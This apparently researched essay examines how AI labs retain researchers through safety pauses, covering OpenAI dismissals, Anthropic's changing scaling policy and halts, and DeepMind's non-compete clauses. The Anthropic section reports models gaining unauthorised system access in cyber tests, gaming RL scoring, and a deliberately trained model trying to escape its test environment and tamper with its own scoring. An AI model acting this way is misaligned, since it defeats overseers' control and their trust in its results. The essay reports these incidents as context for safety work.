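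Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. The company had reason to look for a leak, because The Information had published a story about Astra's design on September 1. Greenblatt denies being the source. Both sides say they want people to be able to monitor how frontier models reason, so the dispute seems to be over who may discuss the company's designs with outsiders, and how.

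The timing made the loss more damaging. OpenAI had paused because it could not adequately monitor and contain its agents, and Korbak and Balesni specialised in monitoring. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute and gave no numbers, but if he is right, that fear could weaken OpenAI's new alert system, which depends on staff being willing to stop a colleague's experiment within half an hour.

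The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to close the company to independent oversight. OpenAI has not entirely closed itself to such oversight. In October it announced that METR and Redwood had assessed its safety systems in a pilot earlier in the year, and that more collaborations would follow. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

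### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety systems team that autumn. In three and a half years he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. He explained his decision in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

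Robinson complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He objected to its practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge, and wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he called two changes urgent. He said AI companies should draw more on safety expertise from other fields, and that before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that they behave safely when nobody is watching.

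OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both by then, and Robinson still thought its approach inadequate. The company halted for two weeks to fix a problem and then went ahead with a major release, which is consistent with the practice he criticised. His second demand would probably require a much longer pause, because it depends on a scientific discovery whose timing nobody can plan.

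Retention bonuses would do little in a case like Robinson's. A company can answer a rival's offer with more money or computing power, but someone who resigns in protest wants the company to behave differently. A longer pause might have kept Robinson while making an ambitious RL researcher more likely to leave. A researcher hired by a rival can help it build stronger models, whereas Robinson used his experience to criticise the industry in public, which he might have hesitated to do under the exit terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024.

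Higher pay could not have kept Korbak, Balesni or Wang, because OpenAI dismissed them after deciding that it no longer trusted them. Clearer rules might have prevented the dispute, and Korbak has asked companies to write down how staff may communicate with outside auditors. Written rules would be especially useful during a pause, when a company may need both more help from outsiders and tighter control of its secrets.

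## Anthropic's pause plans, halted training and mission

Anthropic promised in writing to plan for a pause nearly three years before it halted some of its own training in the summer of 2026. It also says its focus on safety sets it apart from rivals such as OpenAI. Its staff might therefore accept a pause more readily than most, but they may also be quicker to resign if they think the company should have paused and did not.

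### The promise to plan for a pause

The Anthropic employee who corrected Jurkovic in 2023 was probably thinking of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) published the first version that September. The company sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and set stricter security and testing requirements for each higher level. It committed to pause training whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the requirements for them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

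Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and each time its "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. The company aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. If a model fell just short of triggering one test, its effective compute could grow only fourfold before the next, which left some margin.

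If a test raised an alarm before the security measures for the next safety level were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the alarm was false. If it was, staff would write better tests and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay stopped until the company had defined that level and put the measures in place. The researchers on that run would know why training had stopped but not how long the pause would last. A false alarm might pause training for days, while securing a company against determined hackers could take many months.

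Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". During a pause, it would work on the security and other measures that safe training required, and its partners would keep their access to existing models. That access would bring in revenue and provide work for product staff.

The promise covers money and tasks but not staff. It is one of eight procedural commitments in the policy, none of which deals with pay during a pause, new roles for researchers whose runs have stopped, or the risk that they join a rival. Two other parts of the policy would have helped with staffing, though Anthropic did not present them that way. It promised to document and test its procedure for pausing training, much like the practice pauses that Jurkovic later urged. It also planned to forecast, before each training run, how likely the model was to reach the next safety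 level. These forecasts were for people such as executives and directors. Sharing them with researchers would have provided the early warning Jurkovic wanted, but some researchers might have left before the pause began.

Around the time of the UK AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic advised other companies to build such policies into their research and product plans, so that missing a safety deadline would delay training and launches. A capabilities researcher who wants to start the next run therefore has a reason to join the security team whose unfinished work is delaying it, even if she cares little about security. She also has a reason to argue for easier requirements. Anthropic said its security, interpretability and other safety teams had needed to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

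### How the pledge changed

Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024 and version 2.1 in March 2025. The introduction to a version from this period still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

In February 2026, Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

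This makes retention more important. Any lead Anthropic has depends partly on its researchers, so losing a few to a close competitor could shrink that lead until the company no longer thought it could pause. Under the 2023 wording, the same departures would have made a pause more damaging to Anthropic, but it would still have had to pause.

The change also makes a pause harder for staff to predict. Someone who joined in 2024 could read a public promise to stop under stated conditions and take it into account when negotiating pay. Since February 2026, the chance of a pause has also depended on how far ahead the company thinks it is, which a new recruit can hardly estimate. For people who joined because of the original promise, losing it was itself a reason to reconsider working there.

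Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on industry-wide safety, a roadmap of safety goals, risk reports and governance, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has the same structure. Neither version has a section on staff. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* comes closer to the subject, because the company expects many of the roadmap's goals to need large efforts across many departments. A company would also have to get people to work together on safety during a pause, but that gives a researcher with an outside offer no particular reason to stay.

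### What Anthropic halted in 2026

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cyberattack tests. An outside tester had left an internet connection open by mistake. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests.

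Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the halts that followed and earlier ones in the spring.

| When in 2026 | What Anthropic stopped or undid | What staff did instead |
|---|---|---|
| February | It discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was learning to game its scoring | Changed the training tasks, then resumed from an earlier copy |
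| April, for about a month | All changes to the RL environments used in production | Tested and repaired existing environments and rebuilt the review process |
| Early April to early summer | Most new product features and some researchers' pre-training and RL work | Worked on security, safeguards, reliability and privacy |
| After the July incidents | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | Built a system to block escape attempts and moved risky tests to stronger isolation |
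| After the July incidents, for several weeks | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Built similar monitoring for training |

An RL environment is the set of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which a model trains. By August 31, both kinds of cyber evaluation and most RL training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review or better monitoring.

The spring reassignment was the largest known movement of staff. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from pre-training and RL to safeguards and security. According to Anthropic, the engineers moved months before the July incidents, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as news at the end of August. In April the company was responding to a danger it expected, because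 its models had become worth stealing and it was using so many AI agents internally that its old security methods could not keep up. It interrupted research and product work without a public incident to justify the decision.

The 150 engineers were less than 3 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at the end of September, though a larger share in April, when the workforce was smaller. Anthropic did not say how many researchers moved, so outsiders can't tell how much of its capabilities research this interrupted. The engineers probably found the change fairly easy, because much of the new work was ordinary infrastructure engineering, such as closing unneeded network connections and removing old shared services. A researcher who normally designs training methods would have had more to learn.

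Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria can make people more patient because they can shorten the wait through their own work. OpenAI also gave its staff conditions for restarting in September, but Anthropic set criteria team by team, so teams that finished early did not have to wait for slower ones. But people eager to return may do the minimum, and managers under pressure may accept it.

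During the April freeze, the new work was even closer to the old. The people who built RL environments spent about a month testing and fixing the ones they had already built. They needed no retraining, and the results would be useful when normal work resumed. Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and tasks that a model could score well on by cheating.

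Anthropic also gave RL researchers a scientific reason for the repairs. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have done so. In cybersecurity simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations. The comparison shows RL researchers why their environments need fixing, and how cheating in training spreads to other behaviour is itself a research problem. Working on that problem is better than routine security work for someone who might otherwise feel sidelined.

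A safeguard can also fail without anyone resigning or openly objecting. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic did not suggest that the reviewers were trying to avoid delays. But halting risky training depends on many small judgements like these, and staff impatient to resume training could gradually weaken the safeguard.

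There is little evidence about how staff felt. Anthropic said in the August post that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. That suggests support for slowing down if other companies do too, but it is weaker evidence about whether an RL researcher was content to lose several weeks of her own experiments. Signing a letter is also a much smaller sacrifice than losing equity. Anthropic did not report in the post how many employees resigned or asked to transfer.

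The halts were also too mild to test loyalty severely. In the earlier example, moving became worthwhile for a researcher only after more than five months of reduced equity, but Anthropic resumed most RL training within weeks. The spring campaign lasted longer, perhaps two or three months, but researchers who switched to security still worked for a fast-growing company and could expect to return.

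### How staff can tell whether the mission is real

A researcher may stay through a pause because of the value she puts on her employer's mission (M in the earlier calculation), but only if she believes the company will act on that mission when that is expensive. Anthropic has tried to make this believable through its legal structure, its founders' money and its hiring.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. They could defend an expensive pause as serving that purpose. But that status does not require them to pause, and they could also argue that continuing serves the purpose because the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead.

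Public shareholders who disliked a pause could sell their shares and lower the price, but they could not outvote the founders. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors.

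Staff also have some formal power. Zvi explains that employees receive special shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The special shares carry votes on certain matters but no right to profits. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. At OpenAI in 2023, staff could defeat the board only by threatening to quit. At Anthropic, if directors chosen by the Trust ordered a pause that the founders opposed, the founders could try to win a vote with employees' help.

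Employees who have pledged shares to charity may favour caution, but those shares still lose value when the company slows down. If a pause lowered the share price by 30 percent, a pledge of $10 million in stock to malaria prevention would be worth $7 million. The employee who made it might oppose the pause for the charity's sake, and feel less selfish in doing so than a colleague protecting his own house purchase.

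The founders have made the largest pledge, promising to give away 80 percent of their personal Anthropic equity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts their combined stake at about $150 billion at the offer price. If they keep the pledge, about $120 billion will go to charity and the seven founders will keep $30 billion, an average of more than $4 billion each. They would still be extremely rich, so the pledge does not prove that they would accept a ruinous pause, but it gives employees less reason to suspect them of refusing to pause for personal gain.

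Amodei's refusal to match Meta's offers is also useful evidence for staff, because Anthropic risked losing people by holding to its pay principles. The April campaign may have been even more convincing to them, because they could see colleagues move from product and research work to security. A researcher judging whether Anthropic would accept a long pause would learn more from these decisions than from the company's legal form.

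### Asking recruits about a worthless share

Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up on AI because of the dangers and its shares became worthless. The Free Press Journal relayed this from reports by Axios and Fortune. One person who described the interview anonymously online admitted that they would not be happy, but the account is unverified. The question goes further than the proposal, discussed earlier, to warn recruits that their equity "might tank".

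Nobody who has answered the question can later claim that a pause was unthinkable. The question may also screen out people who only want the money, but that depends on honest answers. As an invented example, suppose 60 of every 100 candidates care mainly about the mission and all give a good answer, while the other 40 care mainly about pay. If 20 of those 40 bluff successfully, 80 people pass, and 75 percent of them care mainly about the mission. If the question becomes well known and 36 of the 40 learn to bluff, the share drops to 62.5 percent, close to the 60 percent expected without the question. The press has described the question, so candidates now have a better chance to prepare.

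Base pay for staff software engineers at Anthropic ranges from $350,000 to $850,000, The Free Press Journal reported, and the company had more than 600 open roles. Pay that high gives applicants with no interest in the mission a good reason to learn what to say about it.

Candidates who answer honestly may also change their minds later. A candidate who owns no shares can sincerely accept that they might become worthless. After three years she may own several million dollars' worth, have a mortgage that depends on them and feel quite differently.

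### Rapid growth and new wealth

The money that Amodei reportedly worries about could make committed people rich enough to leave, or attract many colleagues who don't share their aims.

Anthropic's growth makes the second problem plausible. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK, so at least 82 percent of its workforce had joined in the previous 21 months. They arrived after the company had become a commercial success, when joining no longer required much faith. Many may still care about safety, but they have had little time to absorb the culture from the small minority who were there before them.

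Newer staff also have more unvested equity to lose. Someone who joined at the start of 2025 on a standard four-year schedule would own at most about 44 percent of their first grant by the end of September 2026. Anthropic's filing said it expected to record the remaining expense of its restricted stock units over a weighted average of about 2.1 years, which roughly indicates how long these awards will encourage people to stay if the company grants no new ones.

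Longer-serving staff are closer to not needing the job. At the end of June, 51 percent of the paper gains on employees' options had vested, and by the end of September the share was about 61 percent, based on the figures in The Business Times. Early employees with large vested gains can afford either to leave or to stay through a long pause. Those who stay probably do so because they value the work or the mission, and they may be the people Anthropic could most easily persuade to accept a pause.

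After the stock-market listing on November 19, 2026, employees could also see the value of their equity every day. The shares reached $115 on the first day and closed at about $97, a fall of more than 15 percent. In the earlier example, a lasting fall of just over 13 percent made leaving the better choice for a researcher who placed no value on the mission. Few people would resign over one afternoon's trading, but that margin is small compared with the normal movement of a new share. During a pause, staff would see the price fall before they knew how long the pause would last.

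Most existing holders could not sell all their shares for up to 180 days, or until about the middle of May 2027. A pause during that period would hurt employees who had planned to sell as soon as they could, giving them a strong motive to oppose it. Once they had sold, they would have less money at stake. Anthropic therefore has an awkward reason to hope that it does not need to pause before the restriction ends, although a dangerous test result could come at any time.

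### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus for investors, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. The company formally calls its goal of developing AI for humanity's benefit the "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times in the filing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic also says it cannot assure investors it will achieve this purpose. Companies commonly include such disclaimers to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how committed the management is.

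Anthropic's founders called the company a "deeply values-driven organization" in their letter to shareholders, Boston 25 News reported. The company also told investors that competition for qualified employees was "exceptionally intense" and had escalated significantly, according to The Free Press Journal. These statements, together with its warnings about losing key staff and being slowed by its safety measures, contain most of the argument that Jurkovic made in 2023. The remaining step, that researchers would leave because the company had slowed, is an inference.

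Zvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down alone, and wanted any broader slowdown to apply to the whole industry. He also thought the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Some of this is unsurprising, because a prospectus is written to attract investors. But employees read it too, and those who joined for the mission may take what the company tells investors more seriously than what it tells recruits.

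The prospectus also provides figures for checking the 2023 promise about finances. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, and the listing and a private share sale raised another $107.3 billion. It had committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At that rate, the money would cover more than three years of these payments without any revenue. But the total commitment is nearly four times the money available, so a pause that permanently reduced revenue would eventually become unaffordable.

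Paying all 5,300 Anthropic employees the $250,000 top-up from the earlier example would cost about $1.3 billion a year, less than 2 percent of what the company owes for its purchases and leases over the next 12 months. Most employees would not need the top-up, because a training pause would barely affect their jobs. Anthropic could afford to retain its researchers through a pause of a year or more. Its computing contracts give it a much stronger financial reason not to pause than retention costs do, because it must pay for many of the chips even if it does not use them.

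Chips left idle by a pause could help Anthropic keep researchers, as long as it let them use the chips for permitted experiments. But billions of dollars of idle computing power would also pressure managers to define "permitted" broadly.

### Leaving because the company did not slow down enough

Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton left Anthropic in 2026 because, in their view, it was racing or investing too little in safety. Mrinank Sharma had already left in February with his letter about the difficulty of acting on one's values. These departures count against the idea that a strong mission keeps people. Such a mission attracts staff who judge the company by its own standards, and some of them will decide that it has failed to meet them.

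Racing and underinvestment call for different responses. A company that invests too little in safety can move people and chips to safety work while it continues to train stronger models. Anthropic did some of this in the spring, but most teams had returned to their previous work by early summer. A company that is racing has to release or train models more slowly, and moving engineers to security for a few months does not guarantee that. Someone who thinks the problem is racing might see a larger safety team as a way to make the race look acceptable.

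In the August post, Anthropic said that a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, and gave its halts and repairs as examples. It argued that preventing a race across the industry requires governments and companies to act together through a mechanism that others can verify, and it wanted one as soon as possible. This reasonably answers critics who fear that a less careful company would take the lead, but not those who think Anthropic is speeding up the race by taking part, because they want it to slow down before its rivals agree to.

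Coxon and Benton left for reasons other than a pause, so a longer one might have helped to keep people like them. The earlier calculation shows how the same decision can affect two researchers differently. Both receive $0.5 million in cash and $1.5 million in equity, and leaving is worth $1.8 million to each. The first places no value on the mission. The second would give up $0.3 million a year to avoid working for a company she considers reckless, and the same amount to work for one that pauses when it should.

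| Illustrative case | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | Staying is worth $2.00M, so he stays | Staying is worth $1.70M, so she leaves |
| Pause, equity loses 30% | Staying is worth $1.55M, so he leaves | Staying is worth $1.85M, so she stays |

Without a pause, the company keeps the first researcher and loses the second, and a pause reverses this. A top-up of slightly more than $250,000 would keep both during the pause. Without a pause, about $100,000 extra would keep the second researcher too, unless she saw the money as an attempt to buy her silence, which might lower her opinion of the company further.

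A safety researcher who resigns on principle may not want a rival's $2.2 million. If she instead takes a non-profit job that pays $0.3 million, and moving still costs her $0.4 million, she is $2.1 million worse off in the first year. Few people would give up that much money to make a point. More researchers therefore probably share the safety complaint than resign over it, so a company should take a few such resignations more seriously than the same number of departures to a better-paying competitor.

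Employees who disagree with the company but stay may be more useful to a pause than if they left. They can report that a model is unsafe, refuse to dismiss a warning, or volunteer for the repairs. Their usefulness depends on whether they still think the company listens to them. If a company lost its most safety-minded staff before a pause, it would have to carry out the pause with people who are, on average, less willing to accept it.

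## Google DeepMind's paid notice periods and non-compete clauses

A company that cannot persuade a researcher to stay can sometimes delay her move to a rival. In 2025, Business Insider reported that London-based Google DeepMind was doing this to some of its staff in Britain. The contracts of selected employees barred them from working for competing AI companies for up to a year, according to People Matters' *Google doesn’t want its AI talent to join Microsoft or OpenAI*. Nolan gave the range as six to twelve months and added that the engineers still received their normal salaries despite having no work to do.

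DeepMind's arrangement is the closest existing practice to paying researchers through a pause, because the company pays skilled people to stay away from frontier work. DeepMind had not paused anything, however, and was protecting itself against ordinary competition. The big difference is that the payments start when someone resigns. They delay a rival's use of what the researcher knows but give the researcher no reason to stay, and a company that plans to restart its work needs its researchers back.

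### Who has these clauses, and who complained

DeepMind has not published how many of its staff have such clauses. Google told Business Insider that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its "legitimate interests". British judges use much the same phrase when deciding whether a clause is valid, so the reply was partly a legal defence.

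The reports mix two arrangements, garden leave and non-compete clauses, and DeepMind's staff seem to have faced both. During garden leave, the researcher is still an employee serving out her notice, so her employer has to keep paying her. A non-compete clause takes effect after the job ends, and a British employer doesn't have to pay for that period.

The best-known complaint came from Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft. In a post on X on March 26, 2025, reproduced by TechSpot, he told DeepMind's staff that every week one of them came to him "in despair" to ask how to escape notice periods and non-competes. He called the clauses an "abuse of power" and urged staff not to sign them. People Matters attributes the post to Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who also went to Microsoft, but the post shows de Freitas's name and account.

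De Freitas worked for a company that wanted to hire DeepMind staff, so he had an interest in weakening the clauses. One message a week may also mean only a few dozen unhappy people a year. He added that some asked him for a job because their managers had told them this was the way to get promoted. They may have wanted an offer to show DeepMind, and an offer they can't take up for a year gives them less bargaining power. The clauses may therefore reduce the cost of counteroffers as well as delay departures.

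### What a restriction covers in a six-month pause, and what it costs

Take a six-month pause and a researcher with a salary of $500,000, the cash pay in the earlier example.

| Length of restriction | She resigns on the first day of the pause | She resigns halfway through | Salary the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | She can join a rival immediately | She can join a rival with three months of the pause left | $0 |
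| 3 months | She can join halfway through the pause | She can join as the pause ends | $125,000 |
| 6 months | She can join as the pause ends | She can join three months after it ends | $250,000 |
| 12 months | She can join six months after it ends | She can join nine months after it ends | $500,000 |

A twelve-month restriction covers the rest of the pause whenever the researcher resigns during it, but the company spends at least half the money after the pause ends. Those later months still have some value because her knowledge of how to train a model goes out of date quickly, so she is less useful to the rival by the time she arrives.

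The protection is weaker if staff expect the pause. Suppose the pause will last six months, and the company warns staff eight months ahead, as Jurkovic wanted. A researcher with a 12-month restriction who resigns that day can join a rival four months into the pause and work there for the remaining two.

A paid restriction can cost less than a bonus for everyone because the company pays only the people who leave. Topping up the pay of 500 researchers at a rate of $250,000 a year would cost $62.5 million over six months. If 50 of them resigned instead, paying each a year's salary of $500,000 would cost $25 million. The restriction would cost less than the top-up until 125 researchers, a quarter of the group, had left. But the company would lose the work of everyone it paid to wait, whereas the top-up in this example keeps all 500 researchers.

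### How the waiting period changes the decision to resign

Some people will stay because the wait makes a rival's offer worth less than staying. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that a pause leaves the researcher's equity worth 30 percent less for two years. Staying brings her $3.1 million over that time. If she can join the rival immediately, leaving is worth $4.0 million, which is the rival's $4.4 million less the $0.4 million cost of moving. If she has to spend the first year on her salary alone, leaving is worth only $2.3 million, and she stays.

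The result changes if her shares keep vesting during garden leave, as they may, depending on her contract. She would then receive $1.55 million for a year without work, and leaving would be worth $3.35 million, so she would resign. Paying people more during the wait therefore makes it less of a deterrent to leaving.

It also discourages people less if they plan further ahead. Over four years, leaving is worth $6.7 million and staying is worth $6.2 million, assuming the same 30 percent loss and only her salary during the wait.

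A researcher who stays only to avoid the wait before starting another job may not be much use in a pause. She still opposes the pause and has access to the models. Jurkovic worried about people breaking a pause from inside, and restrictions on leaving could create more of them.

### The law in the United States and Britain

California refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete clauses, and since 2024 its law has extended this to clauses signed elsewhere. A British court might still enforce one against an employee who moved from London to California.

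The United States has no federal ban on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, adopted a rule against most of them in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down before it took effect. The commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025, so the law still differs from state to state.

In Britain, a non-compete is generally unenforceable unless the employer can justify it. Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* says the clause must protect a legitimate business interest and be reasonable in scope, duration and geographical area. Mondaq's *Non-Compete Clauses In The UK* adds that the restriction must be proportionate to that interest and limited to the role the employee held. No statute limits the length of a non-compete or requires the employer to pay for it, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*.

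DeepMind would probably have a strong case for enforcing a non-compete against a researcher who knew the training plan for its next model, and a weak one if it had already published the researcher's work. The non-compete's length is harder to defend. If AI methods go out of date within months, a year away is especially damaging to the researcher, and DeepMind would find it harder to show that its secrets need protecting for the whole year. A company that had paused would face a further difficulty, because it would have to justify the clause by its own business interests, and keeping a dangerous skill away from less careful companies might not count as one.

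Many employees never test whether their non-compete clauses are enforceable. According to Ward Hadaway, the British government worries that people obey clauses that no court would uphold. A researcher has good reason to be cautious about challenging Google, since she could lose both the case and the job she hoped to take.

### Britain's plans for reform

On October 9, 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation to stop non-competes from being a barrier to hiring for start-ups and growing firms. He called it the "Bosman ruling for the innovation sector", after the 1995 judgment that let footballers change clubs without a transfer fee once their contracts ended, as Mishcon de Reya's *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026) explains. The headline of Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) went further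 than Burnham, who didn't say in his speech whether he wanted a ban or only a limit.

Earlier attempts at reform give reason to doubt that much will change soon. Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) dates them to 2016, when a business secretary collected more than 80 responses and then lost his post in a reshuffle. In 2023 the government promised a three-month limit, but it lost office the following year without legislating. In November 2025 a new government published options that included a full ban, a ban below a certain salary, and a limit on duration, perhaps three months for companies with more than 250 employees and six for smaller ones.

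Since then, founders of several technology start-ups have complained to the government about non-competes, long notice periods and enforced garden leave, and Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, has also argued for reform. *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* (Ingham, 2026) reports that financial and consulting groups asked Burnham to reform the clauses instead of scrapping them. Most of the employers that Mishcon de Reya surveyed wanted no change. Of the government's proposals, they most favoured a limit on duration, preferably six or twelve months. A twelve-month limit would not affect DeepMind's arrangement, but a six-month limit would halve its longest restrictions.

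Burnham also objected to workers being "held back and unpaid" while they wait. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) suggested that the government might be considering compulsory pay, which its 2025 paper had not raised. DeepMind already pays, so such a rule might cost it little. A three-month limit would matter more, because a researcher who resigned on the first day of a six-month pause could spend the last three months of it at a rival.

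Limiting non-competes alone might not achieve much, because employers can lengthen notice periods and put people on garden leave, as some did after the 2023 promise. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer therefore thought the government might limit notice periods too, and expected more detail with the Budget on October 28.

### Companies whose researchers work in California

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are headquartered in California, so they can't rely on non-competes for most of their researchers, and a rival can start to benefit from a departure almost immediately. They could try DeepMind's arrangement with staff in London, but OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of only 110 employees in 2025.

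In California, a contract that forced a researcher to serve a year of paid notice before taking another job would probably face the same legal objection as a non-compete, though she could agree to take paid leave. Offering her money to stay would be safer for the company. Unvested equity already makes leaving expensive without barring her from any job.

California companies can still protect their trade secrets. Axios reported that Apple, which has lost more than 400 employees to OpenAI, is suing OpenAI for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. However, such lawsuits usually come after the secret has leaked, and a researcher's general skill is not her old employer's trade secret. During a pause, the threat of a lawsuit might stop her from taking documents to a rival, but it would not stop her from starting work there the next day.

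DeepMind's notice periods and non-competes may protect it less if more of its work moves to California. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind staff described a "background pressure" of work moving to Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters. Google denied that power was shifting there and said that DeepMind remained committed to London.

### What studies of non-competes have found

Some of the best evidence on how non-competes affect technical workers comes from Hawaii, which banned them in high-tech employment contracts in 2015. Lobel and Lemley (2021) report a study that found the ban increased mobility among high-tech employees by 11 percent and raised the salaries of new hires by 4 percent. Because the ban covered a whole industry, the result is less likely to reflect other differences between companies that use non-competes and companies that don't.

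SignalFire's figures imply that DeepMind was losing about 12 percent of its recent hires a year. If removing the clauses increased departures by 11 percent, as in Hawaii, that rate would rise to about 13.3 percent, or 13 more departures a year among 1,000 people. A pause that made many researchers want to leave could easily have a much larger effect.

Lobel and Lemley also cite a 2019 study by Evan Starr, in which moving from no enforcement of non-competes to average enforcement was associated with a 4 percent fall in hourly wages, even in lower-skilled jobs. On a package of $2 million, 4 percent would be $80,000 a year. This is weaker evidence than Hawaii's ban, because places that enforce non-competes may differ in other ways, but both findings suggest that non-competes lower wages. Lobel and Lemley argue that wages fall even for people who never signed a clause.

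Neither result applies directly to DeepMind. Paying people while they wait makes leaving easier than under an ordinary non-compete, but a year away probably harms a frontier researcher more than it harms most technical workers. The effect at DeepMind could therefore be larger or smaller than in Hawaii.

### Noam Shazeer and John Jumper

The two most prominent departures from Google in 2026 offer a rough test of whether such clauses restrain anyone. Noam Shazeer announced on June 17 that he was joining OpenAI, which made him its lead for research on model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* said the timing of his departure was not immediately clear. Google thanked him and wished him well, and neither company mentioned a waiting period.

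Shazeer appears to have worked in California, where a non-compete would have had no force. Google instead reportedly spent $2.7 billion to bring him back from his start-up, Character.AI, with a team of his researchers, and he stayed for less than two years.

John Jumper's move is a better test because he worked in London. He announced on June 19 that he would join Anthropic "after taking some time to recharge", according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. That might refer to a waiting period or simply to a rest after nearly nine years in the job. Both companies confirmed the move but gave no start date, according to Roy, Love and Metz's *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic*. A six-month restriction starting on the day of his announcement would end in mid-December 2026, and a twelve-month one would end in June 2027.

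It is unclear whether any restriction applied to Jumper. If one did, it didn't keep him at DeepMind or stop him from naming his next employer the day he announced he was leaving. Two colleagues from the AlphaFold project who also worked in London, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic.

DeepMind might also have struggled to justify a long restriction on Jumper. He had recently been working on AI coding tools, a market in which Google was trying to catch up with Anthropic, so Anthropic probably had less to learn from that work. But it may have wanted him for his scientific work, or for his knowledge of DeepMind's plans, which outsiders can't assess.

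The wider figures suggest the clauses have not stopped people from moving to rivals. In SignalFire's 2025 data, engineers were nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to go the other way. For OpenAI, the figure was eight times. Zeki Data's 2026 count may also miss some recent departures, because it relies on public information and a researcher on garden leave may still appear to work for DeepMind.

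### Lost time, fewer recruits and resentment

A year without work can do lasting damage to a researcher's career because the field's methods become outdated so quickly. In the earlier example, a twelve-month wait would use up a third of the researcher's three-year earning window, and her salary doesn't replace the experience. The extra harm would be smaller during a pause, because she would also be kept from frontier training for a while if she stayed. If she resigned on the first day of a six-month pause, she would miss only the six months of work after her former colleagues resumed.

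Good researchers may also avoid an employer that can keep them idle when they leave. DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa dropped from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, according to the Zeki data that Nolan reported. The clauses could have contributed to the drop, but rivals were expanding in the region, and DeepMind's research and engineering staff worldwide still grew by about 27 percent a year.

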